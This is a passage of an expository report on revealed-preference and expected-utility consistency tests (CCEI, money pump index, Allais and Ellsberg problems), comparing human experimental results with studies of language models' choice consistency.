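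GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so in 1973 Afriat added a score, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). We count a basket as an alternative to the one bought only if it would have cost at most a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent. Lowering *e* removes comparisons, and the CCEI is the highest *e* at which no conflict remains. In the example, each alternative would have cost 8 when the shopper spent 10, so the conflict disappears when *e* falls to 0.8, which is the CCEI.

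Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain what such a score means. Under any well-behaved utility function we attribute to the shopper, they could have been just as well off on at least one of the days while spending about 20 per cent less. Under at least one such function, they could not have saved more than about 20 per cent on any day.

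An agent can get a perfect consistency score even if it could have bought the same goods for less. Polisson and Quah describe a consumer who buys one unit of each of two goods when prices are 1 and two units of each when prices are 2. The consumer satisfies GARP, but could have spent 8 instead of 10 by buying the larger basket when prices were low and the smaller one when they were high. Polisson and Quah think the test is right to allow this, because the more expensive purchase might be food for a festival.

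### The dispute over the CCEI

In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) argues that the index (CCEI) is hard to interpret as wasted income and can rank agents wrongly, giving a higher score to someone with less stable preferences. One reason is that a conflict between choices disappears if any one comparison in the chain is removed, so the CCEI depends on how easily the weakest comparison can be removed.

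Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The money pump as a measure of revealed preference violations*, propose measuring inconsistency by how much money a trader could extract from the person choosing. In the shopping example, a trader could buy the apple-heavy basket for 8 on Monday and sell it to the shopper for 10 on Tuesday. The trader could also buy the other basket for 8 on Tuesday and sell it to the shopper for 10 when Monday's prices return. The trader's profit would be 4 on sales of 20, or 20 per cent.

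The two measures can give conflicting results. In the table below, each shopper makes two purchases that cost 10 each, and the amount shown for each purchase is what the other basket would have cost at the time. Shopper A is the shopper described above.

| Shopper | Other basket's cost, first purchase | Other basket's cost, second purchase | CCEI | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0.8 | 20% |
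| B | 9.90 | 5 | 0.99 | 25.5% |
| C | 10 | 8 | 1 | 10% |

B has a nearly perfect CCEI but would lose more to the trader than A would. C violates GARP but still has a CCEI of 1, because the first comparison is an exact tie and disappears as soon as *e* falls below 1.

Polisson and Quah find the CCEI straightforward to interpret. On their reading, B's score is right because, under some utility function, B overspent by only about 1 per cent on the first purchase and not at all on the second. That seems fair if B has stable preferences and made a small mistake, but we cannot tell from the score whether this is the case. If B's preferences changed between the purchases, no single utility function describes B, and the 1 per cent does not measure real waste. For an agent that will trade with strangers, the money pump index seems more useful.

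The money pump index is also flawed, because a tiny change in a purchase can make it jump. If the other basket had cost C 10.01 on the first occasion, C would have satisfied GARP and the index would have fallen from 10 per cent to zero. Andrews therefore keeps the CCEI and deals with ties in the design of the test. If the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the agent spends its whole budget each time, exact ties have zero probability, so a CCEI of 1 means that the agent satisfies GARP.

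### Testing beliefs and preferences together

An agent might state coherent probabilities and make consistent purchases, yet ignore those probabilities when it bets. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) provides a joint test for coherent probabilities and consistent choices. The test uses the agent's purchases of assets that pay out in different circumstances, without asking the agent for its credences.

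Suppose an agent can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay $1 if it is dry. In one round, rain tickets cost 2 tokens and dry tickets cost 1. The agent has 10 tokens and buys 4 rain tickets and 2 dry ones. In another round, rain tickets cost 1 token and dry tickets cost 2. The agent has 50 tokens and buys 10 rain tickets and 20 dry ones.

These purchases satisfy GARP, because the agent bought more of everything when it had more to spend. But in the 10-token round it bought more rain tickets although they cost twice as much. A risk-averse agent, for which each extra dollar matters less than the last, would do this only if it thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather, which means a credence in rain of at least two thirds. By the same reasoning, its credence in dry weather would have to be at least two thirds in the 50-token round, so no single set of credences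 fits both rounds.

Echenique and Saito's axiom extends this argument to any number of events and rounds. The tester pairs larger payoffs with smaller ones so that each event and each round appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones. The unknown credences and the unknown value of a token in each round then cancel out, leaving only prices. The product of the larger payoffs' prices must not exceed the product of the smaller payoffs' prices. In the example, the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 1 × 1 = 1, so the choices violate the axiom. Echenique and Saito proved that a record satisfies the axiom if and only if one set of credences and one risk-averse utility function for money would account for it. A computer can efficiently check whether a record satisfies the axiom.

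Andrews adds a score, E, which works like the CCEI but ignores small differences in payoff rather than in cost. In both rounds above, the larger payoff is twice the smaller. The conflict disappears only when the test ignores differences of up to a factor of two, so E is 0.5.

A failure on this test is harder to interpret than a failure on GARP. An agent that enjoys risk can fail while maximising expected utility, though Echenique's 2019 survey describes a later method that doesn't assume risk aversion. An agent can also fail because money is worth different amounts to it in different circumstances. For example, the buyer of the tickets might need a few dollars for a taxi if it rains, but have a use for larger sums only if it stays dry. Andrews notes that standard expected utility also excludes *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which some people would want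 in a machine that faces real uncertainty.

In August 2026 Andrews knew of no study that had run this test or a similar one on a language model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) comes fairly close. It offers models pairs of investment portfolios, but each prompt gives the expected return and the risk, so the model has no credences of its own to apply. Two other studies compare a model's actions with the probabilities it states. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presents the same decision in several equivalent ways, such as an instruction to act if the probability exceeds a third and a bet at odds of 2 to 1. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) elicits a probability and a betting decision in one answer. Echenique and Saito's test would also work on an agent whose stated probabilities we do not trust, because it infers credences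 from the agent's purchases.

### How often would random choices pass?

Passing a test means little if almost any agent would pass it. Economists call a test powerful if an agent that chose at random would usually fail it.

*Most Minds are Irrational*, a forum post, works out the power of a test for preference cycles. With *k* options there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so an agent that always prefers one member of each pair can have any of 2^(k(k−1)/2) patterns of preference. Only k! of these patterns, one for each ranking of the options, contain no cycle.

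| Options | Possible patterns | Patterns without a cycle | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | about 3.6 million | 0.00001% |

Three in four agents that choose by coin flip would avoid cycles among three options, so a model that avoids them may still be choosing at random. Avoiding cycles among six options is strong evidence that the model is not choosing at random.

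The power of a GARP test depends on the budgets. In the earlier example, a shopper who divided their money at random on Monday and Tuesday would violate GARP only if each day's basket fell within the other day's budget. The chance is 1/3 for each basket, so the shopper would pass eight times in nine. The test had no power in the ticket example. Anything affordable with 10 tokens was also affordable with 50, with tokens left over, so no pair of purchases that used up both budgets could conflict.

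More rounds and more goods make a test more powerful. Andrews points out that testers can put far more questions to a language model than to a human volunteer, so they have less excuse for using weak tests. Still, few agents choose at random, as *Most Minds are Irrational* concedes about people. A program that always spends half its budget on each of two goods never compares baskets, yet it satisfies GARP however powerful the test is.

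### Measures that need the right answer

A coherent forecaster can be badly wrong. Someone who gives rain in the Sahara a probability of 0.5 every day, and gives no rain the same probability, is safe from Dutch books. To find the error, we have to compare the forecasts with the weather. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives many events a probability of 0.6, about 60 per cent of them happen.

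Incoherence sometimes reveals poor calibration without outcome data. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain every day, at least one of these must differ from the actual frequency by 0.05 or more, because the two frequencies add up to 1. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) derives bounds on calibration from coherence in this way.

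But a forecaster can also be calibrated and incoherent. Suppose it gives rain a probability of 0.6 on half of all days and 0.4 on the other half, and it rains on 60 and 40 per cent of those days respectively. It also gives no rain a probability of 0.5 every day, and half of all days are dry. Each probability matches its frequency, but its probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1.1 on some days and 0.9 on others, so a bettor could profit from the forecaster every day.

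For actions, the counterpart of the right answer is the true value of each option. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use it to score programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. An action's true value is the total reward that the agent could expect if it took that action and then acted perfectly. The measure of irrationality at each step is

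loss = true value of the best action − true value of the action taken

If the best move is worth 10 and the agent makes one worth 8, the loss is 2, even if the agent's information made its move look best. In that case, the move would still be rational under the expected utility theory behind Andrews's tests.

Qian and colleagues add up these losses over a whole task, compare the total in deployment with the average total in training, and prove limits on the gap. Part of the gap comes from differences between the training and deployment environments, and the rest from how well the learning method generalises.

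Researchers tested the theory on a neural network in two small simulated worlds, one with a taxi and one with a walk along a cliff. In training, the simulator replaced 10 per cent of the agent's moves with random ones, and in deployment it replaced none. A standard technique that discourages large weights in the network reduced the average gap from 35 to 15 in the taxi world and from 207 to 150 on the cliff. The taxi result is less certain, because the five runs without the technique had a standard deviation of 23. As predicted, the gap tended to grow when they made the training world less like the deployment world.

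A small gap does not show that an agent is rational, since an agent that acts equally badly in training and deployment has no gap. The true values are also usually unknown outside small simulations, so Qian and colleagues offer a version that uses values estimated by the learning algorithm. But under this version, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate has a loss of zero, however wrong the estimates are. The version measures whether the agent acts on the estimates, which is a form of consistency. To use it, the tester needs access to those estimates.

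### Using the scores in training

Andrews also proposes using the scores as penalties in training. A program would generate betting and shopping problems, collect the model's answers and penalise it by L, 1 − CCEI or 1 − E. A second model could search for problems that produce large violations. The program could also word each problem in several ways, so that the model would be penalised if its choices changed with the wording. These scores suit training because, with few exceptions, they change gradually as the answers change. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) makes a similar proposal, but only for stated probabilities.

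Developers can also train a model on consistent examples. In *GARP-EFM* (2026), Aguiar and Kashaev trained a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfied GARP. Andrews reports that the model then predicted consumers' choices substantially better.

Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it is not clear that answers given in different roles should agree. Even then, a model could avoid the penalty by giving every horse in every race an equal chance of winning. L would then be zero, but the model would be useless to anyone who wanted to know which horse was faster. Andrews therefore intends the penalties to supplement training on accuracy and human feedback.

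## How consistent are people?

A machine's consistency score is easier to interpret when compared with a human one. People often break the axioms of expected utility theory. The frequency and even the direction of these violations depend on who takes part, what they stand to win and how the experimenter describes the options.

### The Allais paradox

Maurice Allais asked his readers to imagine two choices. In the first, option A pays 100 million francs for certain, while option B pays 500 million with probability 0.1, 100 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. In the second, option C pays 100 million with probability 0.11, option D pays 500 million with probability 0.1, and both otherwise pay nothing. Many people choose A and D.

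The conflict shows up if we treat each option as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Independence therefore requires the agent to ignore those tickets. Without them, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so an agent that prefers A must also prefer C. In utilities, preferring A to B means

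U(100) > 0.1 × U(500) + 0.89 × U(100) + 0.01 × U(0)

and subtracting 0.89 × U(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 × U(100) > 0.1 × U(500) + 0.01 × U(0).

Preferring D to C simplifies to the same inequality in reverse, so no utility function satisfies both, however much the person dislikes risk. Choosing A and D doesn't violate the other three axioms, since someone can make both choices and still rank all four options without gaps or cycles. Leonard Savage chose A and D when he first saw the problem, then used a table like this one to persuade himself that he had made a mistake.

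Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The table gives some of the figures they collected, from experiments by John Conlisk, by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, and by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues.

| Experiment | Top prize (2010 dollars) | People | Fit expected utility | A and D | B and C |
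|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, basic version | 8.8 million, imaginary | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 5.7 million, imaginary | 401 | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 28, imaginary | 501 | 78.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 28, real | 524 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Huck and Müller, students | 28, real | 74 | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
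| Baillon and colleagues | 23, real | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

Two of the four possible pairs of answers fit expected utility, so people who flipped coins would fit it half the time. Conlisk's participants did no better. But they chose A and D six times as often as B and C, whereas coin flips would produce those two pairs about equally often.

The last row shows that small real prizes do not make people consistent. Allais built B from A by taking 11 tickets away from the middle prize and making ten of them win the top prize and one win nothing. Baillon's experiment divided the tickets much more evenly, and most people then violated the independence axiom in the opposite direction. So Allais's particular pattern does not always appear, but people still violate the axiom when it doesn't.

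### Unknown odds

Daniel Ellsberg described a different problem in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that they think red is more likely than black. Yellow wins in both of the other bets, so preferring "black or yellow" implies that they think black is more likely than red, and no single set of credences fits both preferences.

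People's typical choices in Allais's problem conflict with expected utility theory, even though they know every probability. Their typical choices in Ellsberg's problem conflict with the idea that people have definite credences at all, and suggest ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds.

### Framing, conjunctions and prospect theory

The axioms also assume that preferences depend on outcomes, not on the wording used to describe them. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Other participants read that 400 people would die under one programme, while the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die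 and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of them chose the certain option, although the programmes were the same.

The Many Labs project repeated this study in 36 samples in 2014 and found an effect about half the original size. One objection to the study is that "200 people will be saved" does not say what happens to the other 400. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) found that the effect remains when the descriptions include this information.

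The *conjunction fallacy* is the error of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People seem to make the error less often when they think in counts. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of people gave a higher figure for the second group. Only 25 per cent did so when asked how many men out of 100. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the Linda problem with 1,032 people and found the effect again, but they found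 no effect with a similar problem about a man called James, so the fallacy depends on the story.

Kahneman and Tversky proposed *prospect theory* in 1979 to describe how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than as total wealth. Losses count for more than equal gains (loss aversion), 2.25 times as much on Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 estimates. People also give small chances too much weight and large ones too little. On the same estimates, a 10 per cent chance counts as about 19 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as about 71 per cent. The step from 99 per cent to certainty counts about ten times as much as the step from 10 to 11 per cent, which would explain why ticket 1 matters so much between A and B and so little between C and D. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put the 1979 questions to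 4,098 people in 19 countries, and the results replicated for 94 per cent of the items, though some effects were smaller.

### Choices from budgets

Allais, Ellsberg and Tversky designed their questions to expose a particular error, so the error rates are weak evidence of how people make ordinary decisions. In budget experiments, each person instead answers many ordinary questions.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues recruited 1,182 adults from a panel that represents Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided a budget between two accounts with different prices, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to do so. They received €0.25 a point for one round, drawn at random at the end. The mean CCEI was 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the inconsistencies.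 In an earlier laboratory version, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, although they faced 50 budgets and so had more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger people, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people on high incomes.

People can have a high CCEI without choosing sensibly. In the Dutch sample, 29 people put almost everything in the same account every time, even when it was the more expensive one. Their choices were perfectly consistent. But the accounts were equally likely to pay, so when that account was more expensive, swapping the two amounts would have given the same chances of the same payoffs for less money. Economists call such choices *dominated*. To detect them, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each choice with the accounts and their prices swapped, since someone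 who treats equally likely accounts alike would choose the same way in both cases. With these copies included, the mean CCEI fell to 0.733.

The scores also predicted household wealth. Among 517 households, wealth was 18 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in the score of the person who managed the finances, after controlling for income, education and age. Other versions of the analysis gave 15 to 19 per cent, and adding further controls changed the estimate little. This is some evidence that the test measures an ability people use outside the experiment, though it is a correlation and the households reported their own wealth.

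All this concerns whether choices fit *some* utility function. *Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) applied a harder test to 168 people, which was whether their choices fit expected utility. Each person made 50 choices among three accounts, each of which had a one-third chance of paying. Dembo and colleagues then calculated a version of the CCEI for each of three requirements.

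| Choices must fit | Exact fit | Score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Some utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| One that never favours a dominated choice | 0% | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

Independence accounts for fewer of the failures here than the Allais paradox might suggest. At the 0.95 threshold, 72 per cent of people failed the second requirement, which does not involve independence, and only another 12 per cent passed it but failed expected utility. Most alternatives to expected utility, including the 1992 version of prospect theory, relax independence but still assume that people rank options consistently and avoid dominated choices, so they address only the less common failure.

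In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of analysis on 154 people who knew that one account had a one-third chance of paying, but not how the other two thirds were divided between the remaining accounts. This is a budget version of Ellsberg's urn. The choices of 20 people (13.0 per cent) fitted some utility function perfectly. Nobody's choices fitted expected utility perfectly, and 28.6 per cent of people scored above 0.9 for it. These scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who knew all the odds.

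Not knowing the odds affected which kinds of theory could explain people's choices. Up to 68.2 per cent of people scored above 0.9 under models that let a person's credences change with the portfolio being considered. One participant almost always bought nearly equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts, so the unknown odds hardly mattered. That person had a CCEI of 0.943 but an expected-utility score of only 0.660. Simulated participants who made random errors showed less of this pattern than real ones, so carelessness alone does not explain it. On average, though, people were only mildly averse to ambiguity.

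### Biases, good habits or confusion?

Kahneman and Tversky saw departures from the axioms as biases, the systematic errors of mental shortcuts that usually work well. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that the axioms are the wrong standard. In his view, which he calls *ecological rationality*, a rule of thumb is rational if it succeeds in the environment where people use it. One of his favourite examples is dividing savings equally among the available funds, which ignores everything known about them. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared this rule with 14 more elaborate methods on seven sets of market data. None did consistently better, partly because they needed more precise estimates than the data allowed. Gigerenzer also argues that people asked about Linda reasonably take "probable" to mean something like "plausible".

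Gigerenzer's standard resembles bounded optimality in that both rate a method by its results, and resource-rational analysis justifies many biases on similar grounds. His standard is a good answer to the claim that the Linda problem shows people cope badly with life. It is less convincing as a defence of the dominated choices in the budget experiments, where people paid more than necessary for the same chances.

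*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) offers another explanation: people may misjudge lotteries because it is hard to work out what they are worth. Participants priced sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 boxes containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box drawn at random. In the other version, called a mirror, they would receive the average of all the boxes, here $22.50, for certain. Any other price for this mirror is a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk. Yet people priced mirrors too low when most boxes held $25 and too high when few did, just as they did with lotteries. Across gains and losses, this pattern was about 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong. People who mispriced one also tended to misprice the other (correlation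 0.68).

On the research blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn reported that he and three colleagues had reanalysed Oprea's data. Three quarters of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. The median participant in the remaining quarter priced mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Of all participants, 21 per cent gave incoherent prices, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance, against about 3 per cent in earlier studies. Careless answers could also create the whole pattern. Prices picked at random between $0 and $25 average $12.50, which is too high for a 10 per cent chance, worth $2.50, and too low for a 90 per cent chance, worth $22.50.

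Oprea replied that parts of the criticism refute claims the original paper does not make, and denied rejecting prospect theory as a description of behaviour. Both sides are probably partly right.

The careful quarter shows that people who understand a lottery can still have real attitudes to risk, but it gives little evidence of how much those attitudes explain everyone else's choices. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of identifying mistaken choices: finding specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are, and checking, as Oprea did, whether the same behaviour appears where it is plainly wrong. The three methods identified different choices as mistakes, so there is not yet an agreed way to tell a mistake from a preference.

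Random slips can also make people look inconsistent when their preferences are not. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky found that 80 per cent of people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, while 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. This is the *common ratio effect*, also due to Allais. Under expected utility theory, dividing both probabilities by four should not change the choice, but it brings the options closer in expected utility, and people slip more often when options are close. Suppose someone always prefers the 3,000 but, because of slips, picks it 90 per cent of the time in the first pair and 60 per cent in the second. They will show the common ratio effect 36 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.4) and its reverse only 6 per cent (0.1 × 0.6), although their underlying preferences fit expected utility.

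Some economists have therefore asked people to price the options instead, and found no systematic effect. In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) argue that pricing introduces its own bias. They prove that a stricter test of paired choices stays unbiased under common models of random choice. When they apply this test to existing data, the effect remains highly prevalent.

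### Which people should machines be compared with?

For a claim about the average person, the Dutch households are a better baseline than the Berkeley students and staff. The Dutch households averaged 0.881 and the Berkeley group 0.954, so a machine could score higher than one group but lower than the other. Scores also vary widely within a group. In the three-account experiment with known odds, the median CCEI was 0.968, but one person in twenty scored 0.787 or less.

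The tasks also have to match. A score from 25 budgets and two accounts is not comparable with one from 50 budgets and three accounts, which is a more powerful test. The three-account experiments also score expected utility separately, which matters because many people do well on the CCEI and badly on expected utility.

Stakes are hard to match between people and models, because researchers can pay people but usually only describe a prize to a model. In Huck and Müller's Dutch sample, the size of the prize mattered more than whether it was real. The share of consistent answers was 78.8 per cent when the $28 prize was imaginary and 74.4 per cent when it was paid, but only 50.6 per cent when the imaginary prize was raised to millions. A model asked to imagine millions should therefore be compared with people who imagined millions.

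Comparisons between people and models also need to treat accidental errors equally. Choi and colleagues treated portfolios within one point of each other as the same to allow for imprecise mouse movements, while a model can type exact amounts. A researcher can also ask a model the same question a hundred times and average the answers, which removes much of the noise that counts against a person who answers once. A fair comparison uses single answers and reports results both for everyone and for those who passed a comprehension check.

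## Are AI models' choices more consistent than people's?

In 2023, a language model scored higher than people on a standard economic test of consistency. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the same budgets to GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, and to a representative sample of Americans. Researchers have since tested newer models on a wider range of choices, and several of the results look much worse. But few of these studies tested people on the same questions, so a model's poor score doesn't show whether a person would have done better.

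### A near-perfect score and how it fell

In each of 25 rounds, the chooser divided 100 points between two goods whose prices changed from round to round. Depending on which of the four versions of the test was used, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each version 100 times on GPT-3.5 and scored every run with the CCEI, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect. They divided their 347 human participants between the original test and two variants, so the human averages below come from only some of the participants.

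| Average CCEI | People, original test | GPT-3.5, original test | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, choice from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

On the original test, GPT-3.5 made no inconsistent choices in 81 to 95 of the 100 runs, depending on the version. Simulated shoppers who chose at random violated GARP 99.9 per cent of the time, so the test could detect inconsistent choices.

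The original wording stated how many units one point would buy. The first variant instead stated how many points one unit would cost. Every budget stayed the same, but the model's score for risk fell to 0.901, close to the 0.881 that Choi and colleagues found among Dutch households. In the second variant, the model chose from 11 preset divisions instead of naming its own, and its score for risk fell to 0.843. People's consistency also fell in both variants, at least for risk and time, but not as much as the model's.

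Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, splitting its points equally when the prices looked unfamiliar and choosing all-or-nothing when given a list. This can only be part of the explanation, because a model that always split its points equally would have scored 1.

The near-perfect scores also probably don't reflect tastes in food, risk or charity, because GPT-3.5 seems to have applied one rule for dividing points to all four versions. When Chen and colleagues estimated a utility function for each version, the model's four functions were almost the same. On these estimates, if one good costs twice as much as the other, the model buys about a quarter as much of it, whether the goods are meat and tomatoes or money for itself and for a stranger. People treated the versions differently, for instance giving their own payment nearly three times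 as much weight as the stranger's.

In the two-good design, every cycle in a set of purchases contains a direct conflict between two purchases, so the test can't detect an agent whose choices conflict only across three or more. A perfect score also doesn't show that choices fit expected utility, which requires a weight of 0.5 on the better of two equally likely payoffs. The model came closer to this than people did, with an estimated weight of 0.508 compared with 0.618.

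### Ranking states of the world

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested preferences about much more than budgets. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first, and combined the answers.

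They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability. If x averages 2 and y averages 1, each with a spread of 1, the model should pick x about 76 per cent of the time.

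A utility function predicted the choices of large models better than those of small ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing by coin flip would produce 25 per cent. The largest models' utilities for lotteries also came closest to the average utility of the prizes, weighted by probability. This held even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as when the lottery was a Democrat winning the 2028 US election and the prizes were wins by each possible Democratic candidate.

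People's preferences might well contain about as few cycles as AI models' do. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that human cycles occur mainly among options of nearly equal value, and that gross violations of transitivity are rare once researchers allow for random slips. Two outcomes picked from a list of 500 unrelated ones are probably seldom that close in value.

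Combining the two orders also hides one kind of inconsistency. If a model always picks option A, whatever A describes, its answers cancel out and the fitted function represents the model as indifferent.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measured this bias in twelve models that answered without writing out any reasoning. Each model chose between two identical investment portfolios labelled A and B. An unbiased model would pick each label half the time and score 1. Nine models scored below 0.1, which means that on average they put at least 95 per cent of the probability on one label. The bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it can determine the choice between two that are almost equally good.

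Swapping the options' labels and averaging the results removes the label bias. After this correction, all twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one with a lower return and higher risk. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C between 86 and 100 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choices.

The models did worse when choosing among three portfolios. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others should not change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom. A score of 0.5 on this test corresponds to a threefold change in the odds. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.503, GPT-4o 0.301 and Gemma 4 only 0.122. The third portfolio mostly changed how strongly a model favoured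 one of the original two, and seldom which one it favoured, so the failure matters most when those two are close.

### The four axioms, with reasoning on and off

Many newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can often switch this off. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on all four axioms of expected utility with reasoning on and off. Across model families and sizes, models followed the axioms more often with reasoning on.

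Tak and colleagues tested completeness by asking each question twice with the options swapped, and counted a changed answer as a failure. They tested transitivity by asking about all three pairs in a set of three options. To test continuity, they offered, for example, $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10. They raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 and checked whether the model switched only once. They tested independence by checking whether mixing both options with the same third option changed the model's choice.

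The last two tests were easier than they sound. Their prompts included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so the tests measured whether the model could follow an instruction and do the arithmetic, and written reasoning helps with that. One independence question was a choice between a 67 per cent chance of $30 and a 67 per cent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who wants more money will choose the first, including the many people who violate independence in Allais's problem.

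The form of the question also affects completeness. Mazeika and colleagues accepted only A or B, so a model could not say it had no preference. Tak and colleagues usually allowed "Indifferent" as a third answer. In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B was offered $20 or $30. It reasoned at length that it could not receive money and settled on "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

### More of a good thing

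A utility function that fits one list of choices may fail on slightly different ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list, increasing the feature that made each statement worth choosing from one version to the next. They kept 100 of these sets after using GPT-5.5 to check that the versions were in the right order. Each model compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, repeating each comparison 20 times.

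If step 5 is better than step 4, a model should choose it over any given rival at least as often. A model that picks step 4 over some rival 50 per cent of the time but step 5 only 48 per cent of the time fails the test for that ladder and rival, even if all the other steps are in order. Ajayi and colleagues call this test strict monotonicity.

The 16 model set-ups passed 59.5 per cent of the time on average. But when Ajayi and colleagues asked directly which of two steps on one ladder was better, the models gave the expected answer 97 per cent of the time. A model could therefore prefer step 5 to step 4 and still choose step 5 less often than step 4 when each was compared with something else.

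| Passed strict monotonicity | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. GLM-4.5-Hybrid, however, did worse with reasoning on. Larger GPT-5.4 models were not always better, since Mini beat the full model both with and without reasoning.

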